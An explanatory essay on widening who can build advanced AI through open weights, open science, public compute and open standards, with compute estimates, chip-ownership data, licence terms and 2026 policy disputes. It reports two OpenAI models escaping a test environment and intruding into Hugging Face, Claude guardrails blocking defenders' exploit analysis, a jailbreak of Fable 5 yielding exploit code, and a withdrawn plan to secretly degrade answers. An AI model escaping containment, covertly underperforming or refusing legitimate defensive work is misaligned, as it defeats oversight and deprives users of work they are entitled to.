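# Open weights, open science, public compute and open standards as ways to spread the capacity to build advanced AI

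## What it takes to build advanced AI, and who holds it now

Advanced AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are very large sets of numbers called weights. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the model predicts text, images or sound well. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and modify it. Many people use such models, but very few organisations can build one that competes with the best. Governments, companies and researchers have proposed four main ways to widen that group: releasing the weights of trained models for anyone to download, publishing how developers make them, paying for computing power with public money, and agreeing open technical standards so that products from different makers work together. Others think the ability to build the most capable systems should remain limited to a few organisations, because some of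 those who gained it would use it to do harm.

Supporters of the four remedies often talk of "democratising AI", a phrase that has caused a good deal of confusion. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four meanings of the phrase. Democratising use means making the technology easier for many people to use. Democratising development means helping a wider range of people take part in designing and building it. Democratising profits means spreading the money made from AI, for instance through taxes or a promise by AI companies to give away part of any enormous windfall. Democratising governance means bringing democratic processes into decisions about the use, development, sharing and regulation of AI.

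One kind of democratisation can advance without another. A free chatbot spreads use very widely but does not spread development, since its users can build only what its owner allows. The kinds can also conflict. If the public wants access to some AI systems restricted, following its wishes democratises governance but holds back the spread of development. Seger and colleagues conclude that wider use, development or profit-sharing is not good in itself, and that its value depends on the interests of the people it affects. The four remedies mainly affect development, so the test for each is who ends up able to build or modify an advanced model. Having all its citizens use a foreign company's chatbot would not give a country that ability.

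### Inputs and stages

Building a model takes compute, data, methods and skilled people, and most builders also need an existing model to start from. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, study and run models. It comes from specialised chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), installed by the thousand in data centres. Methods include the model's design, the mixture and order of the data, the software that coordinates the chips on a single job, and many small tricks that developers find by experiment and often keep to themselves.

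Developers train an advanced AI model in stages. The first and usually the largest is pretraining, in which the model learns from a very large body of data split into tokens (words or pieces of words). Some developers add a shorter middle stage that uses better or more specialised data. Post-training then turns the pretrained model into a useful assistant, reasoner or agent, partly by showing it good examples and partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. Running the finished model to answer questions or do tasks is called inference.

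Post-training uses far less data than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) collects the figures for two small models with published recipes. Olmo 3 7B learned from 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining and 150 billion in the middle stage, and post-training for the whole Olmo 3 family used 45 billion. For SmolLM3, the figures are 8 trillion, 3.2 trillion and 37.5 billion. In both cases, post-training data came to less than 1% of pretraining data. These token counts understate the difficulty of post-training, because good examples are expensive to write or generate, and reinforcement learning also uses compute on all the attempts the model makes. Still, the small amount of data needed is the main reason a group that could never afford pretraining can do something worthwhile with a model somebody else has pretrained.

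At the top of the field, compute costs far more than staff. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 and $1.711 billion on staff. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) takes these figures from the company's filings for its stock-market listing. The ratio of nearly six to one exaggerates the gap a little for building AI, since part of the compute serves customers. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps public databases on the field, puts Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion on compute for research and training and $2.7 billion on compute for inference, out of about $9.7 billion in all. If the same split held in the third quarter of 2026, which is a guess, research and training took around $6 billion of compute, still three and a half times the staff bill. Staff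 are expensive too, and Anthropic's quarterly spending on them was up from $489 million a year earlier.

### Five levels of capacity

People use "able to build AI" to mean very different abilities, which causes much of the disagreement about the four remedies. It helps to separate five levels of ability.

1. Using a model. The user sends requests to a closed model, meaning one that outsiders can reach only through its owner's service, or runs a downloaded model on their own or rented chips.
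2. Adapting a model. The builder fine-tunes it, that is, trains it further on a smaller set of data for a particular purpose, such as answering questions about one country's tax law. This takes the weights, or an owner who offers fine-tuning as a service, and a modest amount of data and compute.
3. Building a new model on an existing one. The builder puts somebody else's pretrained model through long further training and comes out with something that has substantially different abilities. Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities, belongs here as well, because it too depends on a model that somebody else has made.
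4. Training from scratch. The builder pretrains a model from nothing, and so needs all the data, the methods, a capable team and a large cluster of chips.
5. Advancing the frontier. The builder makes models more capable than any that exist. This takes compute on another scale, and also new methods, which a team finds by running a great many experiments.

Adapting a model and building on it differ only in degree. Composer 2, a programming model from the software company Cursor, is a clear case of building on. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developers started with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They continued its pretraining in three phases on a large body of data that was mostly code, then trained it by reinforcement learning to work as an agent. To test whether the extra pretraining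 would still help after reinforcement learning, they ran their recipe on a smaller open-weight model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, with three different amounts of compute, and found that it did. Cursor therefore used downloaded weights both as the starting point for its product and for smaller-scale experiments. It did not have to show that it could have made Kimi K2.5 itself, and a company can stay at level three for years without being able to make such a model.

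### How much compute a training run takes

A simple rule gives the compute for a training run:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and the result is a number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP). *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) credits the rule to Kaplan and colleagues in 2020. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make its prediction (one multiplication and one addition) and about four more to work out how the parameter should change, which gives the six. Inference needs only the first two. If a model uses only some of its weights for each token, only those weights count.

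The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, released Olmo 3 in late 2025. The larger version has 32 billion parameters, and its main pretraining run used 5.5 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion, or about 1.06 × 10²⁴ operations. The chip time this takes depends on the chip's speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists the rated speed of Nvidia's H100 as 1,979 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers. Rated speed usually falls in proportion as the numbers get longer, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, so it is about 990 trillion with 16-bit numbers, a common choice for training. No cluster reaches its rated speed, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. If the chips manage 40% of it, the run needs about 740,000 GPU-hours.

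*Olmo 3* (2025) reports that this run actually took about 9.5 days on 512 GPUs and then 35 days on 1,024, which comes to some 977,000 GPU-hours. The estimate was a quarter too low, which is pretty good for such a simple rule, and assuming 30% utilisation would close the gap.

Olmo 3 took about 56 days from the start of training to the final evaluation, on a cluster of 1,024 H100s. At $2 per GPU-hour, the developers put the cost at $2.75 million, which covers chip time but not salaries. About nine of the 56 days came after pretraining. The developers then continued their best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs to make an improved version, Olmo 3.1. *Olmo 3* warns that the single dollar figures quoted for training a model tend to leave out such later work.

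By the same arithmetic, fine-tuning this model on 100 million tokens would take about 18 GPU-hours at 30% utilisation, or less than $40 of chip time. In practice one would spread the job over several GPUs, because the model is too big to train on one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest training-compute estimate of any model in Epoch AI's database, about 940 septillion operations as reported by Our World in Data, or roughly 900 times the Olmo 3 run. On the same assumptions, training it would take 870 million H100-hours and cost $1.7 billion, though newer chips and lower-precision numbers should make the actual cost lower. About half of the notable models in the database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones, so GPT-6 Astra may not have used the most compute.

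A few million dollars is enough to train a respectable model from scratch, provided the developer already has the data, methods and people. Universities, smaller companies and most governments can afford that. Reaching level five costs far more, and the compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, so anyone who saves enough for today's frontier training run will be unable to afford next year's.

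### Who owns the chips, and who uses them

Epoch AI compares stocks of different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same rated speed at 8 bits. A Google TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s. Actual performance depends on the job.

Ownership of AI compute is very concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These companies, known as hyperscalers, own very large fleets of data centres. Google alone had the equivalent of around 5 million H100s, about a quarter of the world total, mostly in chips of its own design, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together owned just over 5%. That figure excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, but neither seems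 likely to change their share of ownership much. Epoch AI starts from chip sales and divides them among buyers using company accounts, analysts' reports and known data centres, and its coverage is incomplete. The ownership series stops at the end of 2025 because Epoch AI had not finished the data for early 2026 when it calculated the shares.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates AI chip use by five leading American developers in December 2025, with research, training and inference combined.

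| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX |

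Some of these estimates are more reliable than others. OpenAI has disclosed the electrical power of the data centres it uses, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates the number of chips from this. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill gives a similar number, 1.64 million. The main evidence for Anthropic is a memo to investors in which OpenAI estimated Anthropic's capacity, which is not an ideal source because the two companies are competitors. The figures for DeepMind and Meta depend on how their parent companies divide their chips internally, which outsiders mostly have to guess. The ranges for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so much that either may have been ahead.

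The companies that own AI chips are not always the ones that use them to develop AI. Some developers rent, and cloud companies own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Anthropic, for example, trains and runs Claude on more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, and in 2026 it also rented Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that belongs to its competitor SpaceXAI. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, hyperscalers supply chips to their own AI laboratories, but they also rent them to customers and use them to run products such as the systems that choose advertisements and posts.

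Developers can rent compute, so anyone with enough money can train a model without owning a data centre. But a handful of providers, most of which also develop AI, decide who gets capacity and on what terms, and those terms have been getting worse. Anthropic's third-quarter bill included $5.0 billion for compute on short-term commitments, which Anthropic says costs significantly more than compute on long-term ones. Smaller developers can seldom commit years ahead, so they have to pay the higher short-term prices.

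The five developers in the table probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The median estimates for the five add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million by then, but new chips take time to install. If the delay is one quarter, about 16 million were running and the five used 38% of them. If it is two quarters, 12 million were running and the five used about half. As far as anyone can tell, the rest was already in use by smaller developers and for running open-weight models, recommendation systems, and models for images, biology and robotics.

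The labs use most of their own share of compute for purposes other than training finished models. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 served its users. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs, and Epoch AI sees the same pattern at other labs. On the assumptions used above, a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would have occupied OpenAI's whole end-of-2025 fleet for only about three weeks. A newcomer who could pay for one such run would still lack what OpenAI learned from hundreds of smaller ones.

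Newer figures suggest that the use of computing power is becoming more concentrated. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, while spending on compute has grown fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. The two companies' capacity should be growing faster than their spending, since a dollar buys more computing power each year. In an illustration that Epoch AI itself calls naïve, two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own every year while the world total, theirs included, triples. Their share reaches 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. This is not a forecast, because the companies would have to keep finding the money. But Epoch AI also reports that the price of a GPU-hour, which every other builder who rents also pays, rose by about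 30% during 2026, and it thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are the most likely cause.

Chinese companies own a twentieth of the world's stock of compute, but Epoch AI judges that open-weight models like DeepSeek's are not too far behind the leaders in quality. Either methods and people can make up for much of the missing compute, or rented chips and distillation, which ownership figures don't capture, explain much of the result. Which remedy looks most promising depends heavily on which explanation one accepts.

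### The four approaches

A developer who has paid for pretraining can publish the model's weights, and anyone with enough chips can then run the model, fine-tune it or build on it. This makes levels one to three possible at a small fraction of the original cost. Some developers release weights only to approved researchers, but "open-weight" usually means that anybody can download the model. The release may not include the training data or code, and recipients can usually change the model but not make another like it.

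Open science supplies methods and sometimes data. Researchers publish papers, code, data sets, intermediate versions of a model and accounts of what failed. The most complete form is a fully open model, such as Olmo 3, which comes with its weights, its training code, and either its training data or an auditable account of that data. Of the four approaches, open science does the most to produce skilled people, because they learn by doing the work in the open. Seger and colleagues give the example of BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages. More than a thousand volunteers built it over a year, while the start-up Hugging Face coordinated them and the French government provided funding. Open science is aimed at level four and supplies nearly everything needed for it except the chips.

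With public compute, a government pays for computing power and gives it to chosen users, such as universities, start-ups or public bodies, on either state-owned or private machines. The Olmo 3 run used about a thousand H100s for eight weeks, which gives an idea of the size of a useful grant. A programme that awards a few dozen GPUs at a time supports fine-tuning and small experiments, so the size of each award matters as much as the size of the machine. Somebody also has to decide who gets the time. Seger and colleagues point out that control over compute can keep dangerous projects small as well as help worthy ones grow.

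An open standard is a published technical specification that anyone may implement, such as a common file format for weights or a common way for programs to address different makers' chips. Open standards don't directly supply any of the inputs, but they make the inputs easier to combine and replace. This works against lock-in, where changing suppliers costs so much that the customer stays. Anthropic trains and runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Amazon and Google, and can afford engineers to make its software work on all three. A team of twenty will usually write for one kind of chip and then pay whatever its owners ask. If a common standard let the same training program run well on any of these chips, the small team could shop around too.

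## The case for releasing model weights

A company that builds its product on a closed model depends on its supplier, which may later raise the price, retire the model, change its behaviour or close the company's account. The company can then only accept the change or switch to another model. A company that has downloaded an open-weight model has its own copy. The developer can stop publishing new versions, but it cannot change or delete copies on other people's machines, and those copies will work as well in five years as they do today.

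Advocates also argue that open weights let a hospital or a ten-person start-up begin with a model that cost its developer millions of dollars or more, and spend its own money on whatever it wants to add.

### What a holder of the weights can do

The simplest use of released weights is to run the model. Free programs such as vLLM and SGLang load the weights into the memory of one or more chips and answer requests much as a closed developer's service would, but the holder's data stays on machines the holder has chosen. A small enough model can run inside a device with no connection. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) gives the example of a search-and-rescue drone, which cannot wait even the few tens of milliseconds it takes to reach a data centre and get an answer.

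Many holders compress the model first. Quantisation rounds each 16-bit weight to one of a much smaller set of values that fit in 4 bits, so the model takes a quarter of the memory but loses some accuracy. In July 2026, Hugging Face, whose website hosts many open models, used a compressed model to investigate an intrusion into its systems by two OpenAI models that had escaped from their test environment. According to Brookings, it first tried Claude Opus and Claude Fable, but their guardrails blocked much of the work because they treated analysing an exploit as if it were launching one. Hugging Face then worked out what had happened with the help of Nvidia's 4-bit version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A model that analyses exploits for defenders will also do so for attackers, which is the main objection to releasing weights.

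Fine-tuning changes what the model does. A model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices, and each matrix W turns a list of numbers x into another list, Wx. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every entry in W. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common cheaper method, leaves W alone and trains a small correction beside it:

(W + BA)x = Wx + B(Ax)

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The builder picks r, the rank, and keeps it small. W has d × k entries, while A and B together have only r × (d + k). A square matrix 7,168 wide, the width of the attention layers in Moonshot's Kimi K3, has 7,168 × 7,168 entries, or about 51.4 million. With a rank of 16, the correction has 16 × (7,168 + 7,168) entries, or 229,376, less than half of one per cent of the number in the full matrix.

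The builder usually starts with B full of zeros, so at first the model behaves exactly as before. Training then runs examples through the model, measures the error, and changes only A and B. Because A reduces 7,168 numbers to 16 and B expands those 16 back out, the correction can change the output in at most 16 independent directions. This limits what the model can learn, but 16 directions are usually enough to teach it a company's house style or the layout of one country's tax forms. Afterwards the builder can add BA into W permanently, or keep it as a small separate file and swap several such files in and out of the same model. With a closed developer's fine-tuning service, the developer chooses which models to offer and keeps the result on its own machines.

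For a larger change, such as teaching the model a new language, someone with the weights can continue training all of them, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5. This takes far more memory. A standard method stores 16 bytes for each weight during training: the weight itself, the direction it should change, a more precise copy, and two running averages that steady the updates. The model may also lose old abilities as it gains new ones. Developers guard against this by mixing in some of the original training data, which open-weight releases usually leave out.

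Anyone who has the weights can also distil the model into a smaller one. The large model reads text and, at every position, gives a probability for each possible next token. Kimi K3's vocabulary has about 160,000 tokens, so each position yields about 160,000 probabilities, whereas ordinary text shows only the one token that came next. Training then adjusts the small model until its probabilities are close to the large model's. People also distil closed models, but the owner usually shows them only the finished text, which carries much less information, and often forbids distillation.

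### The hardware for Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on its own service on July 16, 2026, and released the weights on July 27. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token, according to its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. Most of the weights belong to 896 "experts", and for each token the model uses 16 of them, plus two that are always on. This reduces computation but not memory use, because the model may use any of the other experts for the next token.

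Moonshot released the weights at 4 bits, after training the model throughout post-training to tolerate the rounding. At half a byte each, 2.8 trillion weights take 1.4 terabytes (TB). An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need 18 chips. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, reported that the actual download is slightly larger, at 1.56 TB. This is because the 4-bit format also stores a scaling factor for each small block of weights, and some parts of the model are probably at higher precision.

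| What the chips must hold | Bytes per parameter | Memory | 80 GB chips, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights at exactly 4 bits | 0.5 | 1.4 TB | 18 |
| The files as released | 0.56 | 1.56 TB | 20 |
| Weights at 16 bits | 2 | 5.6 TB | 70 |
| Everything for training all the weights | 16 | 44.8 TB | 560 |

These are minimums, because the chips' memory must also hold the text the model is processing. H100s usually come in servers of eight, so in practice K3 needs three servers, or 24 chips. Newer chips have more memory, and a single Dell server with eight of Nvidia's B300s can hold the whole model.

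At the $2 per GPU-hour that Olmo 3's developers assumed, 24 H100s cost about $420,000 a year, or nearer $550,000 after the 30% rise in rental prices during 2026. A mid-sized company can afford that, but most university groups can't. The same money would buy about 36 billion tokens of output at Moonshot's own price of $15 per million, or fewer once input charges are included. Anyone who needs less than about 100 million tokens a day would therefore spend less by paying somebody else to run the model. Smaller open models are much easier to run. One with 27 billion parameters takes about 13.5 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter and fits on a good laptop.

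Low-rank fine-tuning of K3 should need only a few servers, since the large matrices can stay at 4 bits. Training all the weights takes at least 70 servers, or 560 chips. By the rule for training compute, training on 100 billion tokens would take about 58,000 GPU-hours at 30% utilisation, which is a little over four days on those chips, and cost less than $120,000. The obstacle is getting 560 connected chips at once, because few providers will rent out that many for only four days.

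### What licences forbid

Someone who has a model's weights may still face legal limits on what they can do with them. The licence in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* repository lets anyone use, modify, fine-tune, redistribute and sell the model free of charge, but sets conditions for larger businesses. A company that sells access to language models, or fine-tuning of them, must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates took in more than $20 million over any twelve months. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display the name "Kimi K3". Neither condition applies to purely internal use, or to use through Moonshot or its certified partners.

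A company like Cursor, which puts a model inside its own product, would probably only have to display the name. The terms are harder on cloud companies. The technology blog Interconnected calls the $20 million threshold "comically low", because almost every platform that resells models already exceeds it. Most users cannot run K3 themselves and rely on such platforms, so Moonshot keeps a good deal of control over who may compete with it. Willison found seven providers offering K3 when the weights came out, but most charged the same price as Moonshot, so there was little price competition.

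Terms can also become stricter from one version to the next. The licence for Kimi K2, a year earlier, had added only the display rule. Nothing in the K3 licence lets Moonshot change the terms later, so current holders can keep using the model under them, but anyone who wants the next model will have to accept its terms. Other developers impose different duties. MiniMax requires anyone who uses its model to create or improve another one, and then distributes the result, to begin the new model's name with "MiniMax". That wording looks broad enough to cover distillation.

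### Two disputes over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, two events within four days gave advocates examples of what can happen when people depend on a closed model. Both involved Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9.

The release came with a 319-page system card, a document about the model's testing and safety. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, preserved a passage from it that Anthropic soon replaced. According to the passage, Anthropic would secretly make answers less useful when users asked for help with frontier model development, such as pretraining pipelines or AI chip design. It might rewrite the prompt, add numbers to the model's internal state to steer its behaviour, or apply parameter-efficient fine-tuning. Anthropic openly sent requests about hacking or biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It expected the hidden limits to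 affect about 0.03% of traffic.

The revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) still gives the reasons for restricting such requests. Anthropic was concerned about speeding up AI development overall, and especially about helping other developers build systems as risky as its own with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, but technical limits would also hold back developers willing to break those terms.

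Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, called the policy "appalling" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would increase the imbalance of power by continuing to use its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging anyone else who tried to do the same. Anthropic apologised the day after the release, said it had "made the wrong tradeoff", and changed the safeguard so that these requests now go visibly to an Opus model.

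Anthropic gave up the secrecy but kept the restriction, which matters more to people who build models. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert concludes that builders need models they can trust, modify and control. By late July they had one, Moonshot's Kimi K3, that was roughly as good as the fallback, Opus 4.8. Moonshot's model card reports scores of 36.6 for K3, 34.1 for Opus 4.8 and 41.4 for Fable 5 on PostTrainBench, which tests how well an AI agent can post-train other models. Moonshot ran K3 itself and took the Opus score from the benchmark's official results, which were run on different chips, so K3's 2.5-point lead over Opus means little. But Moonshot cannot degrade a downloaded copy of K3 if it dislikes what the user is building.

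The second dispute began on the evening of June 12, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards offered to selected security partners. The order applied both inside the United States and abroad, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

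The government did not publish the order or its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) suggests that the legal basis was probably a 2018 export-control law, under which the Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence. According to Futurum Group's *The US Just Switched Off Anthropic’s Frontier Model* (2026), the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited concerns about the models' cybersecurity capabilities. Tom's Hardware reports that an administration official told Axios the department acted after another company said it could jailbreak Mythos, or bypass its safeguards.

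Anthropic traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 into finding software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company called this a narrow bypass and objected that recalling models over such findings would essentially halt new releases across the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that every model the company tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit code.

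The department lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had first agreed to a set of security commitments, which Anthropic says include giving the government earlier access to new models. The restored service had a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests than before. After July 7, subscribers had to pay for Fable 5 through usage credits.

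Futurum Group, a firm of technology analysts, called the shutdown fresh evidence for open-weight models. It is good evidence that customers can lose a closed model overnight through no fault of their own, but weaker evidence about who can build AI, since most customers lost the use of a finished product for 19 days. A government ordered the shutdown, and governments can also forbid companies to use open-weight models or developers to publish them. But a government would struggle to recall copies that people had already downloaded, especially in other countries. That may reassure a buyer in Europe, but not an official in Washington who thinks the model is dangerous.

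### The open letter of July 2026

People in Silicon Valley were soon arguing over whether to ban some open models, as Feng (2026) described in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans on Chinese open source*. On July 23, Stan (2026) reported in *White House* that a White House official had accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 with banned Nvidia chips and by distilling American models. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed.

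On July 24, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026). They argue that open weights let organisations build on advanced models without training one from scratch, create competition among chip makers and cloud companies as well as model developers, and protect customers from lock-in. They admit that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. They respond that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure, which can break in ways outsiders cannot detect.

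The signatories rely heavily on the history of open-source software, which now runs most of the internet, but model weights are less like source code than they suggest. A programmer can read source code to find and fix a faulty line, but nobody can read 2.8 trillion weights that way. A model's training data and training code are the closest equivalent to source code, and most open-weight releases lack at least the data.

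The letter asks US policymakers for more compute for start-ups and researchers, and for investment in shared data sets, tools and evaluations. It also asks them to avoid premature restrictions on open models and sweeping restrictions on distillation. The signatories want targeted legal and commercial measures against anyone who unlawfully extracts value from a closed model, with everyone else left free to use distillation. Brookings goes further on Chinese models and opposes a ban outright, arguing that it would weaken American companies' incentive to innovate and invite retaliation.

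Most of the original signatories would gain from what they ask for. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, and would rather have thousands of customers than a few very large ones, some of which design their own chips. Dell sells servers and advertises one for Kimi K3. Microsoft rents out compute. Mistral, Arcee AI and Black Forest Labs publish open-weight models, Hugging Face hosts them, and Perplexity and Replit build products on models and want them to be cheap. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in start-ups that would otherwise pay the developers of closed models. These interests don't make the argument wrong, but they mean that the number of signatories adds little support for it.

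The list of signatories later grew to more than 200, in Microsoft's copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It includes Lambert's Interconnects, Amazon, Google and OpenAI. Anthropic is not on it, which fits both its warnings about risk and its business of selling access to closed models. OpenAI and Google also sell closed models, but they gave up little by signing because the letter does not commit signatories to releasing weights.

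## The case for open science and fully open models

A team that downloads Kimi K3 can run and modify it, but cannot find out what text Moonshot trained it on, in what order, or which approaches Moonshot tried and abandoned. The team is therefore not much closer to making such a model itself. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford University, raised this objection soon after Nvidia and its co-signatories published their letter. He agrees with the letter but considers it incomplete. In *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (August 2026), published by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, he calls the release of weights alone "open distribution" rather than an open model. Weights are enough to run a model, but people who want to check it, improve it and build the next one also need the training data, the code and the tools.

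Landay argues that without the data, nobody can study how it shaped a model's cultural assumptions or audit how fairly it represents different groups of people. He also points out that nearly every big advance in model design came from published research, including the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and the mixture of experts that Kimi K3 uses. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and other groups could rebuild it from the paper and train it on their own data. This history is therefore better evidence for publishing methods than for publishing data sets.

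Most people who build on open models start from the same few. Around 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads from Hugging Face, which hosts more than two million, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*. The Initiative, the non-profit that approves open-source software licences, argues that if developers don't release their data and code, everyone who builds on their models inherits their design decisions without being able to examine them.

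### Two definitions of openness

The Open Source Initiative's 2024 definition of open-source AI requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. To allow this, the developer must publish the weights, the complete code for processing the data and for training and running the model, and "data information". Data information means enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. The developer must describe all the data, including any that it cannot share, and list where to get the rest, even if some of it costs money, but it does not have to publish the data itself.

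Meta's Llama models fail this test. Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data* points out that Meta uses a modified licence and does not disclose where the data came from, although Mark Zuckerberg regularly calls Llama open source.

*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) proposed a different scheme, which the Linux Foundation backs. It sorts 17 components of a model release into three classes, each of which includes everything in the class below.

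- Class III, Open Model, covers the architecture, the final weights, a technical report, test results, and short descriptions of the model and its data.
- Class II, Open Tooling, adds the code for training, running and testing the model, along with the test data and supporting software.
- Class I, Open Science, adds the training data, the code that prepared it, a full research paper, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training.

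Every component needs a suitable open licence except the training data, which may come under any licence or none. A model does not qualify for any class if its developer adds restrictions to the licence for the weights. White and colleagues would not call BLOOM open, for instance, because its licence restricts how people may use it.

The two schemes overlap considerably. According to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the Initiative's draft definition used 11 of the framework's components. The schemes differ mainly over data. A developer who trains on hospital records and describes them carefully can meet the Initiative's definition but cannot reach Class I. Publishing the weights under a standard licence with a one-page summary of the data can be enough for Class III, but the Initiative would not accept that as open source. Landay says his institute's standard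 is Class I, but he would accept a thorough, auditable account of the data in place of the data itself, a looser standard than White and colleagues set.

The table classifies Kimi K3 and Olmicro, a group of five small models that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released on November 30, 2026.

| Component | Class that first requires it | Kimi K3 | Olmicro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | III | Public | Public |
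| Final weights | III | Public, with licence restrictions | Public |
| Test results | III | Public | Public |
| Code for running the model | II | Public | Public |
| Training code | II | Not public | Public |
| Training data | I | Not public | Public |
| Code that prepared the data | I | Not public | Public |
| Checkpoints from during training | I | Not public | 1,707 across the five models |

Olmicro belongs in Class I if Ai2 used its usual open licences throughout. Kimi K3 would qualify for Class III at most, but Moonshot's conditions for large businesses exclude it from that class too. It also fails the Initiative's definition on the licence, the training code and the data.

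### What the fully open projects have built

Ai2 made the Olmicro models for researchers with little compute. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* reports that the smallest model, with 275 million parameters, takes about a day to pretrain on a single server of eight Nvidia B300 chips. The largest, with 2.7 billion, takes about a week on 16 such servers. It averages 56.5 on Ai2's own set of tests, against 56.7 for SmolLM3, which is slightly larger and was trained on more than twice as many tokens. A trend line that Ai2 fitted to the scores of the four smaller models predicted the largest model's score to within 0.3 points. If that holds for larger models, a group can test many ideas on small models before paying to train a large one.

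The largest release announced as fully open comes from Abu Dhabi. In September, MBZUAI (2026), a university that specialises in AI, announced six K2 Horizon models with up to 375 billion parameters, and said that each came with its weights, code, training data and methodology. The model card for the largest, *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8* from IFM, the university institute that made it, has links labelled as training code and pretraining data, but the text below them says that the data, the training code and the checkpoints "will be released". IFM's *K2 Horizon 7B GGUF* lists the checkpoints for the 7-billion-parameter model as already released. Until the remaining materials for the largest model are released, it is open-weight but not fully open.

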